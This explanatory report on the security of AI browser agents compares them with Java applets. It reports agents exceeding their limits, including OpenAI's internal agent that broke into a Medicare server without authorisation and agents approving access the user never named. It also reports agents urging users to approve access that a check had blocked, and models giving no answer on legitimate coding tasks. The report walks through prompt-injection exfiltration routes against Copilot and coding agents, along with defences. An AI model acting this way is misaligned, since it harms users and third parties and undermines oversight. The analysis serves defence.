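2. The agent can fill in a field, or act on any other site, if the action is free of untrusted influence or if the receiving site has permission to read the data.

Any other action needs the user's approval, except that SPIDES never lets the agent run its own code in a page.

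Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 linked websites they had built, with 56 ordinary tasks, 56 attacks and five models. No attack succeeded, and the agents completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the tasks. With SPIDES, GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate was about five percentage points lower than that of an unprotected agent. Claude Opus 5.5 did better with SPIDES than without it, partly because hiding passwords and suspicious messages avoided some refusals by the provider's safety filters. SPIDES roughly doubled the estimated cost of a task, to between $0.37 and $1.42. It required 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard.

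The zero result follows from the design and holds only if the labels are right. The researchers labelled every page themselves and assumed that the user always recognises a dangerous request. On the real web, thousands of site owners would have to add labels and keep them accurate.

Zverev and colleagues compare this to the information that sites already provide for screen readers. Iqbal doubts it would work, because websites have been slow to adopt even established security measures, and their owners often do not know what outside scripts will add to their pages. Iqbal seems to have the stronger case for the web as a whole, but a few large services, such as email providers and banks, could still add labels where they would give the most protection.

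Iqbal's alternative, INTACT, works without help from websites. It records which script created each part of a page and shows the model one element at a time, so text in an advertisement never reaches the decision about the checkout button. The harness then allows only what that element could normally do, and asks the user before acting on content from outside companies. On 1,091 real pages with added attacks, 12.8% of the attacks got past INTACT's planning stage, compared with 73.1% for a conventional agent. The attacks that got past INTACT's planning stage could only trigger a consent request to the user. INTACT disrupted 3.7% of tasks. It does not yet cover attacks that spread over several pages, and its protection depends on how well users judge the consent requests.

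Hossen moves the check to the website that receives the request. Before the agent starts, the website gets a list of exactly what the user's task authorises, such as access for one named company to one named account. The agents sent the unauthorised request in all 70 attack runs, and the website rejected it every time. It accepted all 73 requests named in the user's task. The check works even when an injection has fully misled the model, but each website has to build it, and somebody has to translate the user's words into the list.

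### Has repair failed?

Browser agents do not yet meet the first condition for a precedent, which is that attempts to repair the technology fell short. Applets were patched for 18 years, whereas the repairs that look strongest for agents appeared between June and October 2026. These repairs exist as research software, so attackers have not had a chance to find ways around them, nor users to complain about them.

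There is less evidence that training alone can make it safe for an agent to read any page while it has full access to the user's accounts. That idea resembles the original promise of the unsigned applet. Anthropic's recent figures suggest that training can make successful attacks rare, but an attacker can reach many agents with little effort by planting an instruction on a page. If 100,000 agents read that page and 1% of the attacks succeed, 1,000 users would be affected.

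SOPGuard, SPIDES, INTACT and Hossen's check all take some of the decision away from the model, and each one interrupts tasks, requires extra approvals or makes work for website owners. Vendors may not accept these drawbacks, since they sell browser agents on convenience. The FTC's case against Oracle showed that a known remedy does little good until it reaches people's computers. If vendors leave such checks out, agents could go on failing for years even though researchers know how to make them safer.

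## Whether the danger lies in the browser or in the model

Withdrawing browser agents would do little good if the same attacks then did the same damage in other products built on the same models. The danger from applets lay mostly in the browser. An applet was a stranger's program that could do harm by escaping from the sandbox. Servers had the same flaws in their Java library but seldom ran strangers' programs, so most of this danger disappeared when browsers stopped loading applets. However, Log4Shell later gave attackers another way to run their code on servers.

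A browser agent is a program that the user has chosen and trusts. It already holds the user's authority, so an attacker only has to mislead it and does not need it to escape from anything.

### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy" for such a program comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler there that had permission to write files in its own folder, which held the compiler's statistics and the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records.

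The compiler's code had been correct until someone gave it permission to write in that folder. After that, it had authority from both the company and the user, and it couldn't specify which authority it was using for which file. Tymshare's engineers tried adding rules, but every new permission opened holes in programs that had been secure, and every restriction broke legitimate programs. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, he needed fourteen logical operators.

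Hossen explains that a browser agent acts with the authority of the user's session, while the web page supplies the target, such as a button to press or an address to enter. In one test, the user's task specified an account called Billing Workspace Archive, but the page requested access to a different account, Billing Workspace. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve access to the page's account in all five runs, and only Hossen's check at the website stopped it. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and sent no approval in eight runs.

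Java also had confused deputies. About a third of the working exploits that Holzinger and colleagues collected reached a sensitive method through a trusted one. Those deputies were ordinary code, so Oracle could correct a method to check the whole chain of callers, and the corrected method then did so every time. An agent's deputy is the model, which has to work out from text what to do next. Nobody knows how to correct a model in a comparable way, and the same model may run in a browser, a mailbox and a programming tool.

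### Injection outside the browser

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant in Microsoft's office software that answers questions using the user's email and files. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three ways to steal data through Copilot by sending the user an email. The user did not have to click on anything or even open the message. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the attack began when the user asked Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot then retrieved the email along with other material and followed the instructions hidden in the email.

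The three attacks differed in how the data got out. In the first, Copilot put confidential information into the address of an image, and Microsoft's Bing service passed it on by fetching the image. In the second, Copilot saved a document containing a similar link, which Microsoft's systems later opened. The third used Copilot's code interpreter, a sandbox for running short programs. The sandbox was supposed to have no network access, but the researchers got around that restriction and sent the data directly to an outside server.

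Microsoft patched all three routes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, which is a clear advantage over Java's updater. But the last patch came at least twelve weeks after the security company Cato reported the flaws. Cato knows of no affected customers, but complained that "too little progress has been made" since it disclosed a similar flaw in June 2025. Copilot had gained new features since then, and each of the three attacks used one of them. Closing a route does not stop the model from following planted instructions, so new features may open more routes.

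Other researchers reached Copilot by different paths during 2026:

- Underhill (2026), in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, reported in June on a flaw that could have exposed data after a single click.
- Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, used a malicious document to open a live channel into a user's chat. The attacker could then send Copilot one request after another and read the replies.
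- TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* described a chain of flaws that used malicious links and planted false entries in Copilot's memory. Microsoft patched it.

Tools and add-ons connected to an agent give attackers another route. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes how a malicious Skill, an add-on for another Microsoft agent, could fetch commands from an attacker's server and send back any data the agent could reach, including email, shared files and chat history. A malicious Skill is more like an applet than a planted email is, because the attacker supplies a component that the agent loads.

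Security vendors produced most of these findings, and they showed that the attacks were possible but did not count victims. Still, none of the demonstrations required a browser agent.

Coding agents, which read and change software projects, have the same weakness. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports a test of 30 cases with malicious instructions in emails, files and web pages. The attacks succeeded in 23.3% of cases against OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, and in 16.7% against Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, a difference of only two cases. Claude Code also completed 36.7% of the legitimate tasks, compared with 70.0% for Codex.

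Newer models handle prompt injection better. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examined hidden instructions that people had placed on GitHub and tried them on current models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did the legitimate task and pointed out the injection in 24 of 43 runs. It gave no answer in another 16, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave none in 22. Giving no answer blocks the attack but leaves the work undone, and in a few runs the models gave no answer even after the researchers had removed the hidden text. Another model, apparently a small one, contacted an attacker's address and printed settings from the machine it was running on. Agents that handle every new bug report are the most exposed, because small, fast models are the natural choice for that work.

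Both the weakness and the improvement therefore carry over between products. The software around the model matters too. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) measured attacks through poisoned files in a software project. When the user asked the agent to run the project's tests, the attacks succeeded 51.3% of the time with GPT-5.4 in Codex, but 11.8% of the time with the same model in OpenCode, another coding agent. The user's phrasing also had an effect. With GPT-5.5 in Codex, attacks during project setup succeeded 12.5% of the time after a terse request and 32.5% after a vague one full of typing errors.

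Some dangers, such as BragJack, come from the browser product alone. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar attack, in which another browser extension could forge a user's click with six lines of code and make Claude's Chrome extension read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Claude's extension never checked whether the click was real. Withdrawing Claude's extension would end that attack.

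### Harm without an attacker

In June 2026 an agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and nobody had told it to attack anything. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another government body.

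Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent turned to Medicare's statistics portal. Without an account or password, it found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. According to OpenAI's email to the agency, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had seen patient records, personal information or login credentials.

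In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the Medicare breach, which happened during internal training and evaluation. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the incident does not show how often a released product would behave this way. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that OpenAI's agents also breached the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach internally only in August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs.

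The agent seems to have treated an access restriction as one more obstacle to getting the data. Defences against prompt injection would not have helped, because the agent had not read any planted instructions. Withdrawing consumer browser agents would not have helped either, because it was not working in anyone's logged-in session.

Even so, part of OpenAI's remedy was to limit what its agents could reach. Smalley and Greig report that the company blocked live internet access in those research environments and gave agents stored copies of web pages. As long as the block holds, an agent there cannot break into a live server, even if it tries.

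### What the mode changes

A hypothetical example helps to separate the model's part in the danger from the browser's. Suppose that people give browser agents 10 million tasks a day, and that one task in 1,000 leads the agent to a hostile page. If 1% of those 10,000 encounters end in a successful attack, attackers hijack 100 agents a day. The harm they can do depends on what each agent can access.

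| Mode | What a hijack can reach | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with pasted text | The conversation | Give the user a false answer or bad advice |
| Remote browser without logins | Public websites and the details of the task | Leak those details, post spam or attack other websites |
| Remote browser with one account | Everything in that account as well | Read, send, change or buy things there as the user |
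| The user's own browser | Every account where the user is logged in | Move data between accounts, or use the mailbox to reset other passwords |

The chat in the first row has no access to files or email and cannot load outside images. Copilot also looks like a chat window, but ReLeak turned it into a way to steal company data. In the third row, the risk depends heavily on which account the user chooses. An agent with access only to a supermarket account can order too much food, while one with access only to an email account may be able to get into most of the user's other accounts.

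Better training reduces the number of hijacks. If the attacks' success rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, there would be 10 hijacks a day instead of 100, each as harmful as before. Moving the tasks to a narrower mode leaves the number at 100 but reduces the loss from each. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the average hijack costs $1,000 in the user's own browser and $100 in a remote browser with one account. Losses would start at $100,000 a day. Either change alone would cut them to $10,000, and both together would cut them to $1,000.

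The two changes are equal in this arithmetic, but the narrower mode is more dependable, because an agent cannot empty a bank account that its browser is not logged in to, however the injection is worded. Training is less dependable because attackers can keep rewording an injection until it gets through. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, argues that in security "99% is a failing grade", because a motivated attacker will find whatever gap is left.

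A steady 100 hijacks a day is also unrealistic. Agents that run on the same model are likely to be hijacked by the same text, so an attacker who finds a wording that works could hijack thousands of them before the provider reacts. Willison sees one advantage for OpenAI: it can monitor all its users for new attacks and respond quickly. That shortens an attack, but it doesn't help the people whose agents were hijacked before the response.

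The example also assumes that attacks are equally common and successful in every mode. The results for Codex and OpenCode suggest that success rates can vary widely with the surrounding software. People who paste text into a chat have usually chosen it, whereas an agent may visit pages its user never sees. The real difference between the first row and the last is probably larger than the difference in loss per hijack.

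### When the access is the product

The most serious objection to withdrawing the riskiest mode is that doing so would also withdraw the product. Honest applets, such as a chessboard, had no use for the access to users' files that attackers gained by escaping the sandbox, so browser makers could remove that access and still offer chess on a web page. But an agent that books a table and emails the user's family needs the same accounts that an attacker wants. In *AI Injection Attacks*, Lawrence expects ordinary users to find an isolated agent much less appealing.

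The objection holds for only some tasks. Comparing hotels or collecting product reviews requires no login. OpenAI launched Atlas with a logged-out mode, which it recommended for tasks that did not involve the user's accounts. Willison called this "very smart" and already lets coding agents use websites in the same way.

For tasks that needed an account, OpenAI advised users to keep to well-defined actions on very trusted sites. It suggested that adding ingredients to a shopping cart was safer than asking the agent to review the user's emails and do whatever was needed. Willison considers it unfair to leave such decisions to users. Keeping to trusted sites is also weak protection because, as Lawrence points out, many of them display comments and advertisements written by strangers. OpenAI added a Watch Mode, which was supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites if the user looked away.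 When Willison tried it on GitHub and a banking site, the agent kept working.

A better answer is to give the agent access to less than the whole account, allowing only certain actions on certain things for one task. Hardy's remedy for the compiler was to have the user give it a capability, a kind of key that both identifies one file and permits writing to it. The compiler would use that key to write the debugging output, so it could not be tricked into using its own authority over the billing records.

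An agent buying groceries could likewise be allowed to fill one shopping cart but not to pay or read past orders. If hijacked, it could still ruin the shopping list. Hossen's check limits the agent only partly. The agent keeps the full session, but the website rejects any grant of access that the user did not name in the task.

Narrower grants don't work well for vague requests. Hossen's request to complete any pending setup named no web address, so the website would have rejected even a legitimate address, and the user would have had to repeat the request with the address included. A request to deal with the morning's email would have the same problem, and that is the kind of work people want to hand over. A grant broad enough for that task would allow most of what an attacker wants.

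An attacker can also misuse whatever the permission allows. If an agent may send one message to the user's accountant, an attacker can still mislead it about what to write. Hossen adds that a hostile page could direct the agent to another function of the website that has the same effect but no check.

Blocking the agent may also fail to stop it from misleading the user. In 49 of the 53 runs in which Hossen's check stopped the agent from approving access, the agent told the user in its final report to approve it. A user who followed that advice would grant the access that the check had blocked.

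Each website would also need to know that an agent was using the session, and to receive the list of permitted actions through a channel that no web page could alter. A company that runs agents on its own software could do this fairly soon because it controls both the agent and the software, but the maker of a consumer's agent does not control the websites it visits. Hardy also found that systems which added capabilities to older permission mechanisms sometimes had the drawbacks of both, and most websites would be adding capabilities to ordinary logins.

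None of this would have stopped the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, because it was not using access that anyone had granted.

Browser agents therefore meet the fourth condition only in part. The confusion arises in the model and would persist if the model ran in a mailbox or a programming tool. The user's own browser determines how much damage a single mistake can do, so no longer letting agents run in it could prevent large losses even if just as many attacks succeeded. Applet users gave up very little for their safety. People who use agents for tasks they can state precisely might not give up much either, but those who want an assistant to run their accounts would lose most of what they wanted.

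## Who could withdraw browser agents, and by what steps

Google alone could end applets in Chrome because an applet ran only if the browser loaded a plug-in. Browser agents reach web pages in several ways, and no company controls all of those ways. The table lists who could switch off which agents. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Who | What they could switch off | How fast | What would escape |
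|---|---|---|---|
| Browser makers | Their own built-in agents, and extensions in their browsers | Days | Other browsers, and agents that work from the screen |
| Extension stores | Agents that come as extensions, such as Claude in Chrome | Days | Complete browsers such as Comet |
| Model providers | Agents that use their hosted models | Minutes or hours | Agents that change provider or run an open-weight model |
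| Websites | Agents on their own pages | Days, if they can recognise the agent | Agents that look like an ordinary visitor |
| Employers | Agents on computers they manage | Days | Personal computers and accounts |
| Governments | Products sold in their territory | Months or longer | Open-source software that people install themselves |

### Browser makers and extension stores

Google, Microsoft and Perplexity each make both a browser and the AI features in it, so they could turn off their own agents with an update, much faster than Google phased out NPAPI. But a company that withdrew its own agent would lose a product it had invested in, and might lose users to a competitor that kept one. Browser makers gave up little when they dropped Java, which belonged to Oracle.

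This conflict of interest doesn't rule out withdrawal. Google dropped NPAPI even though its own plug-ins used it. Google might also withdraw an agent with access to every account if a more limited agent could do most of the same work.

Mozilla is more independent, because Firefox's AI Mode can read pages but not act on them. But Mozilla can't switch off anything in Chrome, and it has sided with Perplexity in court. In a brief filed in April, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, joined Mozilla and three other organisations in asking an appeals court to overturn an order against Comet. Mozilla could take this position without thinking Comet is safe, because a browser maker has reason to worry about websites deciding which browsers their customers may use.

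Google controls the store that distributes Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, so it could refuse the extension's updates, stop new installations and disable existing copies. It has used the store this way before, against new NPAPI plug-ins. But Google offers a competing agent, Gemini, in the same browser. If it removed Claude and kept Gemini, Anthropic could reasonably suspect a commercial motive, even though Claude's ability to run its own code in web pages would give Google a security argument. A published test that applied to both agents would make such a decision easier to defend.

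Comet and BrowserOS don't depend on the store for their agents. Both are complete browsers based on Chromium, whose code Google has published and can't take back.

Browser makers also have no interface like NPAPI that they could remove to stop all agents. An agent that works from screenshots needs only a picture of the screen and control of the mouse and keyboard, which operating systems also provide for remote support and software testing. Agents that read text often use the accessibility tree, and removing it would prevent blind people from using the web.

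### Model providers

Most browser agents send each step of a task to a model on a provider's servers. The provider can stop such an agent by refusing its requests, even if the user never updates anything. Nobody could do this to the old copies of Java on people's computers.

Anthropic could end Claude in Chrome at any time and leave its chat service and API running. It has less control over agents that other companies build on its models. Perplexity's Comet browser has run on Claude, but Perplexity could switch to another provider if Anthropic cut it off. Anthropic would also have trouble finding every small developer with a browser agent, because a screenshot of a web page sent to Claude could equally come from a company testing its own site. The main providers would all have to act to stop such agents, and three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have sold or offered browser agents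 themselves.

Providers can't recall open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so no provider can switch off an agent that someone makes by connecting BrowserOS to a local model. Netskope, a security company, reports that 41% of organisations use Ollama, a program for running models locally, and that Google's Gemma 4 is by far the most popular model there. The 41% figure covers every use of local models, and browser agents are probably a small part of it.

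The applet withdrawal also had workarounds, such as running the old Java plug-in in Edge's Internet Explorer mode. The withdrawal worked because people with an ordinary browser no longer ran applets by accident. Withdrawing the main commercial agents could have the same effect, as long as local agents remain difficult to set up. People who did set them up might be in more danger than before, since smaller models made more mistakes with SOPGuard, the defence that tracks where data came from.

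### Websites and Amazon's case against Perplexity

A website can refuse to serve an agent if it can recognise it, as Amazon has tried to do with Perplexity's Comet. In its complaint, Amazon says it set up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and alleges that Perplexity released a version that got around it within 24 hours (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*).

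On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer wrote to Perplexity's chief executive, accusing the company of persistently refusing to operate openly in the Amazon store and telling it to stop using Comet's agents there (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

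On 9 March 2026, Amazon won an order from Judge Maxine Chesney requiring Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected there. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order while it heard the case and cancelled it on 4 August.

The decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. When a user asks Comet to find a product, its assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions. Only the browser on the user's machine contacts Amazon. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the help of a tool, so Perplexity was unlikely to have broken either law. They also worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary users to criminal charges, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

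On 10 September the appeals court declined to reconsider its August decision. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the August opinion, in which the judges wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The judges did not decide whether agents were safe, and they left open other claims against Perplexity.

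Amazon is now pursuing one of those. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity in the complaint of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal because the August decision relied on a particular account of how Comet communicates with Amazon. The court appears not to have ruled on the amended complaint by early December.

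On 20 September, the evening before it filed that complaint, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating the store's conditions. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself, though Amazon was evidently able to recognise it. Amazon also complained that Muse seemed to store customers' login details, whereas Meta had said at launch that Muse couldn't see passwords. The Comet episode suggests that such a block may last only until the agent's vendor changes its software.

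The August ruling may also steer companies towards the more dangerous design. Wilson Sonsini advises makers of agents to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the websites their tools visit. Following that advice means running the agent in the user's own browser rather than in a remote browser on the provider's machines, although the remote browser can be much safer if the user stays logged out. The court did not say that remote browsers are illegal, but a cautious company now has a legal reason to prefer the user's browser.

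The public also cannot rely on websites to block agents for security reasons. Amazon objects to Muse partly because it bypasses the personalised parts of the store, which is mainly a commercial concern. Banks and email providers have a better reason to worry about hijacked agents, and if a few of them blocked agents, they would protect the accounts where an attacker could do the most damage.

### Employers and Gartner's advice

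Companies can block browsers and extensions on the computers they manage, and some were considering this before Gartner recommended it. *With AI browsers, IT pros consider a severe strategy* (Hurley, 2025) reports that IT staff were discussing blocks in November 2025, when one AI specialist said nobody yet knew the right defence.

Gartner's December report, *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, cited the risks of prompt injection, stolen login details, company data sent to outside AI services, and costly mistakes such as booking the wrong flights, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*. Gartner also worried that employees would have the agent complete their security training. It expected some risk to remain and thought cautious organisations might need a longer ban. Javvad Malik of the security company KnowBe4 disagreed, arguing that "blanket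 bans are rarely sustainable" and that companies should assess each AI service instead.

Nobody seems to have counted how many employers followed the advice. The best figures on use come from October 2025, before Gartner issued it. Briefly's *Keep AI browsers out of your enterprise, warns Gartner* cites the security firm Cyberhaven, which found that 27.7% of organisations had at least one user with OpenAI's Atlas installed, including 67% in the technology industry and 40% in finance. Atlas came out only that month, so employees had adopted it before most companies could have written a policy. Palo Alto Networks' *AI and the New Browser Security Landscape* (2026) describes security disclosures as slowing employers' adoption, but the company sells browser security and doesn't measure Gartner's influence.

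Later figures on AI use in general suggest that a complete ban would be hard to enforce. In Netskope's 2026 data, 56% of workplace AI users used only applications their employer managed, while 44% used personal ones at least some of the time. The share using personal applications had been falling for years, but it stopped falling around March and then partly recovered. Netskope concludes that companies have chosen to limit personal AI tools instead of trying to eliminate them. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) found that 47% of workplace AI conversations took place in personal accounts. Most of these are probably chats, which a company could allow while still blocking browser agents. But an employee can also open work email on a home computer with an agent installed, where the employer's block won't apply.

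Gartner urged companies to be the first to stop using browser agents. That would reverse what happened with applets, when companies with old internal software were the last to give up Java in the browser and browser makers created exceptions for them.

### What governments can order

The European Union's AI Act treats an AI system, such as a browser agent, separately from the general-purpose model inside it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the Act applies to companies outside the EU that sell there, so the American vendors aren't exempt.

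Article 3 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) distinguishes withdrawal from recall. Withdrawal stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall requires the provider to take back, take out of service or disable systems that customers already have. An order to remove Claude in Chrome from the extension store would be a withdrawal in this sense, and an order to disable installed copies would be a recall.

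Article 79 of the EU AI Act governs systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. *Chapter IX*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the enforcement rules, sets out the procedure. A national authority first examines whether the system complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority can tell the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, the authority can restrict or ban the system. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

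The EU AI Act's withdrawal powers may be hard to use against a browser agent. A successful prompt injection doesn't by itself break the Act, and the strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A general-purpose browser agent isn't listed as high-risk, though using one to screen applicants could bring it under those rules. Authorities can also withdraw high-risk systems over missing documents or registration under Article 83 of the Act. But according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the July amendments delayed many high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

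For general-purpose models, the power belongs to the European Commission, which can request under *Article 93* that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. This power has also applied since 2 August 2026. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Withdrawing a model would end its chat service and programming interface along with the browser agent. The equivalent for Java would have been banning it from servers to get rid of applets. The Commission can also request measures against a serious systemic risk it has identified in an evaluation. These measures might include limits on a single product, but nobody seems to have tested this.

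Which regulator is responsible also depends on who made the model. Since 27 July 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had sole responsibility for systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. It would therefore handle Gemini in Chrome and Claude in Chrome. National authorities would normally handle Comet when it runs on another company's model, so very similar products could receive different decisions.

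The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it opened an inquiry into AI companies in 2026. A case brought by the commission would not necessarily end in withdrawal. Its case against Oracle led only to better warnings and help removing old versions of Java.

Governments can give advice much faster, as US-CERT did when it suggested disabling Java in browsers before Oracle had a fix, but they can't force anyone to follow it.

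### A staged withdrawal

Browser agents thus meet the second condition in a technical sense, because a handful of companies could switch off most of the agents people use, and could do it faster than anyone removed applets. But the companies with the most control also sell the agents, so they may postpone a restriction when it would be expensive. Agreeing in advance on what would trigger each restriction would make it harder for them to delay.

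The sequence below follows the applet case. The triggers are suggestions, and no vendor or regulator has adopted them.

| Stage | Counterpart for applets | Trigger | Who already does this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Off by default | Click-to-play in Firefox | Independent tests cannot show that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed | Anthropic and OpenAI in part, since users must install their extensions |
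| 2. Permission for each site | Chrome's list of sites allowed to use plug-ins | Testers steal data from one logged-in site through another, and the vendor has no working fix after 90 days | Anthropic in part |
| 3. Logged-out use only | Apple's emergency blocks in January 2013 | Attackers use a method against real users before the vendor can stop it | Nobody as a general rule; Atlas offered it as an option |
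| 4. Logged-in use only in managed workplaces | Microsoft's exemption for internal sites | A second such attack within 12 months | Nobody |
| 5. Removal of logged-in use | The end of NPAPI in Chrome | Use falls for a year to below 5% of the browser's users, and the main tasks have a substitute | Nobody across a whole product line, though OpenAI retired Atlas |

The 1% in the first trigger comes from Anthropic, which called even that attack success rate a meaningful risk. A vendor would need many tests to show that its own rate is lower. If no attack succeeds in *n* independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic's 129 scenarios for Opus 5 were therefore too few to show a rate below 1%. That would take about 300, and a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000, provided the tests resemble the attacks users will face. An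 outside group would have to keep changing the attacks, because vendors could train their models to pass a fixed test.

Comet may already have met the second trigger. It leaked data between sites in most of its SOPBench runs, though these used imitation websites, and Perplexity may have improved it since. With per-site permission, an agent asked to read the news couldn't open the user's bank or mailbox unless the user had allowed it on those sites. When Anthropic introduced its Chrome extension in 2025, it said users could grant or revoke access to individual sites. In Chrome, the software chooses the sites instead of the user.

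A permission setting protects people only if it works. Chen (2026), in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*, reported on 30 November that users were suing over whether Comet's setting for access to browsing history worked. The court has not yet ruled, but in a staged withdrawal it would be sensible to have someone other than the vendor check that each setting works as described.

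The third stage is an emergency measure that the vendor would lift once outside testers had confirmed a fix. Until then, users could still have the agent compare prices or read reviews, but not book with a saved card. Apple's first block on Java was similar in that it ended for users who installed Oracle's repaired version.

It may be hard to tell when real attacks on browser agents have begun. Antivirus companies could detect Java exploits on their customers' computers, but a hijacked agent may leave only ordinary clicks in the user's account, so the best evidence is probably in the vendor's own records. For the third and fourth triggers to work, vendors would therefore need to be required to report confirmed attacks to an outside body. Otherwise, a vendor could delay a restriction by not disclosing them.

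At the fourth stage, the public would have only logged-out agents, while companies could keep logged-in ones on their own systems. Companies can decide which sites an agent may visit and build checks like Hossen's, which reject any action the user's task did not authorise. They can also absorb a loss better than most households. This exception might last for years, as a similar one did for companies that still needed applets.

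The last trigger uses the 5% threshold from Google's list of popular plug-ins. Java had fallen below it six months before Chrome turned NPAPI off by default. Low use alone is a poor signal because every new product starts with few users, so the trigger also requires a year of decline and a substitute for the main tasks. If many people keep using logged-in agents at work, the sequence would stop at the fourth stage, much as browser makers restricted Flash for years before they could remove it.

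## AI access that has been withdrawn while the model stayed available

The stages above would be new for browser agents, but the idea of taking away part of a released model's access dates back to at least September 2023. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), published that month by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, lists what a developer could do if a model turned out to be dangerous after release. Much of its approach comes from the way companies respond to computer break-ins.

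### The 2023 list of responses

The list has five groups of measures, from mild to drastic:

1. Restrict users, by blocking some people or admitting only approved ones.
2. Limit how often people or programs can use the model.
3. Restrict capabilities or features, for example by filtering dangerous answers or letting the model answer questions but not carry out tasks.
4. Restrict uses, for example by banning high-stakes applications or stopping the model from browsing the web and using other tools.
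5. Shut the model down, which can mean taking it off the market, cutting the power or destroying it.

Developers can combine these measures. In one invented case, a company raises the number of requests that customers can send per hour. Agents that used to stall after a few minutes now run without interruption, and some people use them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services, and lifts it months later. The model stays on sale throughout, but it doesn't work well as an agent for most customers while the limit is in place.

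Withdrawing browser agents would combine two items on the list, the limit on carrying out tasks and the limit on browsing. The list has no separate entry for closing one product while others keep using the same model. O'Brien and colleagues were mainly concerned with catastrophes such as engineered pandemics, which are far more severe than an emptied bank account. They expected, though, that companies might sometimes shut a model down over lesser harm.

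They also warned that withdrawal gets harder as more people depend on a model. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before either had many users who relied on it. The three authors therefore advised developers to decide beforehand what would trigger a restriction, to write the possibility into customers' contracts and to prepare a fallback. They excluded open-weight models, whose developers cannot enforce such limits. A 2024 follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, repeated the main options and added that developers would need continuous logging and monitoring to use them.

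### What the companies' safety frameworks cover

AI companies now use many of these measures. OpenAI filters dangerous requests, looks for customers who misuse its models, and reserves some cybersecurity and biology capabilities for approved experts. The written commitments are narrower. The *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 commits OpenAI to sufficiently reducing the risks of a model with "High" capabilities before deploying it. For "Critical" capabilities, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

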